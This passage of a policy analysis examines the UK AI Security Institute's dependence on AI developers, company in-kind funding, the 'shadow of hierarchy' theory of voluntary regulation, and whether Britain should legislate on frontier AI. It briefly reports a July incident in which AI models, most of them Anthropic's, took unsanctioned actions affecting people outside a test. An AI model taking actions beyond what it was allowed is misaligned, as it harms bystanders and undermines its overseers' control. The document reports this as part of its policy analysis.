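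The companies are contributing their £200 million in kind, not in cash. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give computing, credits for its models and access to relevant models that it restricts to trusted users. Anthropic will give credits, similar access and technical support. A laboratory can spend credits on the company's models but not on salaries or freezers. Credits may also cost the company much less than their face value. If a company could provide £100 million of usage for £40 million (an invented figure), the true size of its gift would be closer to £40 million.

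This help is still valuable, because a laboratory that studies how AI could make a pathogen more dangerous, or help to develop a vaccine, needs the strongest models, and the companies can offer versions that ordinary customers can't buy. But its scientists will build their methods around those models. After three years, a team with hundreds of working programs for Claude would find it slow and expensive to switch. The companies would gain a government customer used to their products, and perhaps some goodwill from ministers deciding how to regulate them.

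The government listed the laboratory separately from AISI's £120 million, so these contributions don't pay AISI to test anyone, but they increase the wider government's dependence on two companies that AISI tests.

### The worry about independence

Company support could affect AISI's judgement even if nobody offered a bribe. For example, AISI's staff might find an embarrassing fault in a model a week before its developer signs an agreement to support a government laboratory. They might then delay publication, soften the wording or spend longer looking for a reason to doubt the result. Each decision could seem reasonable to the people who made it, and the public would see only a slightly milder report.

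The Alignment Project raises a smaller version of the same problem, since companies have an interest in which research gets funded. OpenAI says it had no say in the selection, and the independent panel and conflict-of-interest rules protect the choice of individual projects reasonably well. They do less to protect the fund's overall direction, because two of its seven advisers have ties to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though both are also experts whom such a fund might want.

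AISI's conduct over the July incident answers the worry about its dependence on developers better than any written rule could. It published a count attributing 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's model, at a time when it presumably wanted to test Anthropic's next model. It also admitted its own mistakes. An institute mainly trying to please developers would have been tempted to say less. But this is one case, and AISI would have found it hard to keep quiet because the incident involved real people outside the test. Outsiders can't know whether AISI has softened or left out other findings.

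AISI probably depends on developers more for access to their models than for money. The Treasury could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million without much difficulty, but only a legal right of access could replace a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. AISI's staff would therefore have a reason to avoid offending developers even if no company had ever given the government money. Refusing company donations would remove an obvious conflict of interest but leave this larger one in place. AISI could reduce it by committing in advance to publish certain results on a fixed date. It could also announce whenever a developer had released a major model that it had not tested; in September the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the *Financial Times* rather than from AISI.

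Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI as a possible "honest broker" in international research, because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. Its dependence on American models makes that role harder, and the biosecurity laboratory will have the same weakness. Being able to switch between OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models would protect scientists if one company withdrew, but not if the White House told all three to cut off foreign users, as it told Anthropic to do in June.

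## Whether voluntary tools work without the threat of legislation

Leading developers agreed in principle to government testing in November 2023, before AISI had any free tools or grants to offer. They may have wanted expert help, and they may also have expected Parliament to make testing compulsory if they refused. If they did expect that, AISI's influence has depended partly on the threat of legislation, and it should weaken as companies stop expecting a law.

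### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of expectation the *shadow of hierarchy*, a phrase that the German scholar Fritz Scharpf made well known in the 1990s. Scharpf was interested in negotiations where the state seems to bargain as an equal but could end the talks and impose a decision. Even when no one mentions a law, an industry will probably offer more to a minister with a majority in parliament than to one without.

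Eckert and Héritier (2007) define the shadow as a credible threat of legislation, executive intervention or court rulings. Whether a threat is credible enough to affect a company depends on what is at stake. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, after subtracting whatever the company gains from it. Let *L* be what a law would cost the company, *p*₀ the chance of that law if companies refuse to cooperate, and *p*₁ the chance if they cooperate. The threat gives the company enough reason to cooperate when:

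*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose a law would cost a company £200 million, and cooperation would reduce the chance of it from 30% to 20%. The company should then be willing to spend up to £20 million on cooperating. The threat of a law gives the company no reason to cooperate if nobody expects the law either way, or if the law is certain and cooperation can't prevent it.

If the company gains more from cooperating than it spends, *c* is negative and no threat is needed. The prospect of a law therefore matters most for requests that developers least want to accept, such as delaying a release.

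### What happened in European industries

Many of Germany's voluntary environmental agreements began as offers from companies that wanted to head off legislation. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Héritier and Eckert, examines whether environmental policy worked the same way at the European level. It looks at why companies in the plastics and paper industries began regulating themselves and how well it worked.

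The threat of legislation made the companies willing to regulate themselves. But once they had prevented the legislation, the threat faded, and control over the agreements was weak. Héritier and Eckert attributed one industry's better results to differences in market incentives. A threat can therefore lead companies to sign an agreement, but how well they carry it out may depend on whether doing so is profitable.

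A credible threat does not always achieve even that much. Meyer studied self-regulation in European intermodal transport, in which a container may travel by lorry, train and ship. The industry believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and public bodies had fairly strong control over the private process. According to the theory, the threat should have worked under these conditions, but it did not have the desired effect.

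The studies cover only a few industries, so they can't settle how companies behave in general, and regulating packaging is very different from testing an AI model. But they do make it hard to argue that the threat of legislation is enough by itself. They also give AISI a reason to worry about what happens after companies conclude that legislation is no longer likely.

### The law that Labour promised

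A British law on frontier AI probably looked most likely in the year after Labour won the July 2024 general election. According to the *UK DIP brief*, a proposal by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The new government then told the Commons science committee that it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

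In July 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, repeated that the government would bring forward AI legislation, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No bill seems to have followed, and by April 2026 ministers were emphasising a different approach. Narayan told an MP that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), meaning that a medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. "Vast majority" left room for an exception for frontier models, but Narayan no longer emphasised one.

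*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives a good reason to doubt that regulating use is enough. The committee found that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital, for example, is usually less able than the developer to identify a fault in a model, and it can't retrain the model to fix it.

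Developers' cooperation did not follow the rise and fall of the promised law:

| Date | Prospect of a British law | Developers' cooperation with AISI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sunak's government is in no hurry to legislate | Leading developers agree in principle to testing |
| May 2024 | The Commons science committee wants the next government to be ready to legislate | The same committee worries that some developers have not given access |
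| July 2025 | Clark repeats Labour's promise of legislation | Anthropic backs the Alignment Project |
| October 2025 | No bill has appeared | AISI has tested more than 30 models |
| February to April 2026 | Narayan emphasises regulation at the point of use | OpenAI backs the Alignment Project |
| September 2026 | Narayan keeps all options open | AISI does not receive Mythos 5.1 |

The concern in May 2024 was based on "suggestions" that AISI had been unable to test some models, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*. The committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused, Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reported. By October 2025, after a year of promises and no bill, Parallel Parliament had published another of Narayan's answers, which put the figure at more than 30 models. On the whole, cooperation grew while a law became less likely.

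This is some evidence against the idea that the prospect of a British law kept developers cooperating, but it isn't a strong test. The 30 models include some that AISI tested after release, which may not have required special permission, and developers were releasing more models anyway. The companies may also have thought a law could return to the agenda at any time. When AISI lost access in the autumn of 2026, the pressure came at least partly from Washington, so the US government's influence mattered more than the prospect of a British law.

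### How far a British law could reach

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could still regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and set conditions for selling any model in Britain, as it does for imported medicines. But AISI wants to test models before they are released anywhere, and a foreign company could leave the British market rather than accept this condition.

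A company's option to leave the British market limits how much a British law could cost it. If Britain provided 4% of a company's revenue (an invented figure), the company would lose at most that share by leaving, whereas delaying a release everywhere would delay income from all of its customers. A British law could probably get a foreign developer to file a report or allow two weeks of testing, but it would be much less likely to make the developer withhold a model from the rest of the world.

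The threat of legislation is weaker still for models that anyone can download. The committee warned that Chinese developers are producing more of these models, and that the models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A British court could order a company to stop offering such a model, but copies would remain on other people's computers.

Other governments may supply some of the threat of legislation that Britain cannot. A developer that expects the European Union's AI Office to demand safety evidence has a reason to practise with AISI first. AISI then benefits from EU law but has no say in how strictly the EU enforces it.

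### Ten gaps, and what free tools could do about them

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report called AISI's work "invaluable", but found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would get a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that anything would happen when AISI and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe.

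The third problem would remain even if every developer gave AISI all the access it wanted. More testing might narrow a disagreement, but at present the developer still makes the final decision.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. AISI's existing tools and research could help with most of them but could not close any by themselves:

| Gap that the committee identified | What AISI's tools and research could contribute |
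|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk | Measurements on which to base a threshold |
| No legal power to obtain models | Nothing |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Inspect, and people who know how to use it |
| Too few controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Advice on sandboxes and research on AI control |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | Tests and research on safety cases |
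| No compulsory incident reporting | Research on how to investigate incidents |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | Evidence for the decision |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Tests of downloadable models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Logs that might help to show what a model did |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The committee thought that no single measure would be enough, so it proposed combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Research institutions would measure the risks and inform ministers accountable to Parliament, who would decide which risks society should accept.

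### The government's position

Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, senior officials appeared before the committee with de Zoete of AISI. Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that they admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. A threat this vague gives a developer little reason to do anything burdensome.

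Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four principles that he wants governments to agree on during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

1. People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
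3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Byrne told the prime minister that these echoed the committee's report, and the two do overlap considerably. The main difference is enforcement, since Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not announce a law obliging them to accept it.

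The same announcement included a bill with penalties, but for other organisations. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, data centres and essential services such as hospitals and water companies will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will face tougher fines if they neglect security. If an AI agent attacked a water company, the company would be legally required to report it, but the agent's developer would only be asked to follow Burnham's second principle.

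An international agreement could solve the problem of jurisdiction if the United States and China signed it and enforced it at home. AISI is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting in Miami, so its technical work would reach those governments directly. But those governments do not have to accept the standards, and developers would have little to fear from an agreement without penalties. The committee has started collecting evidence on a convention.

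Burnham may still have made a law more likely. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The theory that companies cooperate to avoid rules doesn't easily explain why a company would ask for them. The company may be sincere, or it may expect rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

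### Substitute, complement or delay

The best argument for treating AISI's work as a substitute for law is that it can influence people outside the reach of British law. A researcher in Beijing can use Inspect, and a developer in California can apply a result from the Alignment Project, without anyone settling which court has jurisdiction. Engineers can update a test within days, while Parliament may need a year to amend an act. Developers have also fixed faults that AISI found, although no law required them to.

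Tools, grants and research funding work best when the developer and AISI want the same thing. They don't want the same thing when they disagree over whether a model is safe, which is the committee's third problem. There seems to be no example of a developer accepting a serious loss because of AISI's free tools or grants, and a substitute for legislation would sometimes have to achieve that.

The argument that voluntary tools complement legislation is stronger. A law that required developers to test for dangerous abilities would achieve little if nobody had good tests or knew how to check the results. AISI could supply both from the day the law took effect. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it hoped to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". A regulator could then require practices that engineers had already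 tried, instead of inventing untested rules.

This preparation could help AISI even before there is a law. Developers have more reason to fear a government that could publish workable rules in three months than one that would need three years to work out what to require. In the earlier inequality, AISI's expertise raises *p*₀, the chance of a law if companies refuse to cooperate. It may also lower *L*, because well-informed rules waste less of a company's time. A lower *L* weakens the threat a little but should also weaken the industry's opposition.

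Critics fear that AISI delays legislation by making voluntary cooperation look sufficient. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". The member rejected claims that it was too soon to legislate and that a country must choose between regulation and innovation.

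Ministers' answers to MPs give the critics some support. In July 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, ministers each pointed to AISI's work when answering questions about compulsory testing or independent assessment. Ministers can more easily turn down a request for a law when a respected institute already appears to be doing the job. The shadow of hierarchy theory also predicts delay, since companies that respond to the threat of legislation cooperate because they hope to make a law less likely.

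Close contact with the industry could have a similar effect. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. Clifford had earlier advised the prime minister on AI. People who move between the government and the companies may come to prefer arrangements that both sides find comfortable, though the appointment doesn't show that Anthropic changed any policy.

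It is hard to show that AISI caused the delay. Ministers had other reasons to hesitate: they hoped for economic growth, and it is difficult to write rules for a technology that changes every few months. AISI also gave Burnham much of the evidence for his warning, which increased the pressure to act. In those answers, ministers cited AISI's testing and research on risks, and nobody seems to have argued that the free availability of Inspect makes a law unnecessary. If AISI's work has delayed legislation, its tools and grants have probably contributed very little to that delay.

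### Whether powers would cost AISI its trust

An engineer at an AI developer who suspects a weakness in a safeguard can tell AISI today without risking a fine. If AISI could fine companies, their lawyers might want to read every message first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a similar argument. It supports a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes making AISI a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

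AISI seems to see its own position in much the same way. On 12 October, the day before the hearing, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". ControlAI wants AISI to have the authority to set and enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised this. That overstates the government's promise, which was to put AISI on a statutory footing with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary collaboration with developers.

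The hearing on 13 October gave little reason to expect developers to unite against a law. Beforehand, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee had proposed asking the companies whether testing before release should be compulsory. Byrne afterwards described "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. Byrne favours new rules and may have exaggerated, but companies that disagree about regulation are unlikely to all withdraw from AISI in response to it.

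Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". That month, the company launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it, though the American government may have left Anthropic little choice. Still, the episode suggests that AISI could lose access to a developer that favours government action, even when AISI has no powers for the developer to fear.

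Former OpenAI employees gave the committee another reason not to overvalue what companies share by choice. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo described pressure to soften public statements and said that some internal research and forecasts were never published. Steven Adler, another former researcher, described resistance to calling the technology "dangerous", but accepted that the company's culture may have changed since late 2024. Both were talking about what OpenAI told the public, and it may have been franker with AISI. But outsiders can't check, and when testing is voluntary, the company decides what to tell the tester.

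Parliament could give AISI a right to see models without giving it the power to punish anyone. Air accident investigators work in roughly this way. They can demand evidence from an airline, but their job is to find the cause of a crash, and other bodies handle penalties. Such a right would bind a company based in Britain more firmly than one in California, and it could not protect either company from a White House order.

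The difficult part would be deciding what AISI should tell the regulator. If it reported every small fault, developers would become as cautious with AISI as with the regulator, but if it kept a serious danger secret, the arrangement would fail when it mattered most. Parliament could let AISI keep minor faults confidential while a developer repaired them and require it to report severe ones. Companies would argue about which faults were severe, but they would know the rule before they shared anything.

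A right of access would not fully replace trust, because a law can oblige a company to hand over a model but can't easily make an engineer mention a vague suspicion that something is wrong with it. Inspect depends much less on trust, because anyone can read its code before running it. Developers might also use Inspect more if they expected a regulator to ask for the logs.
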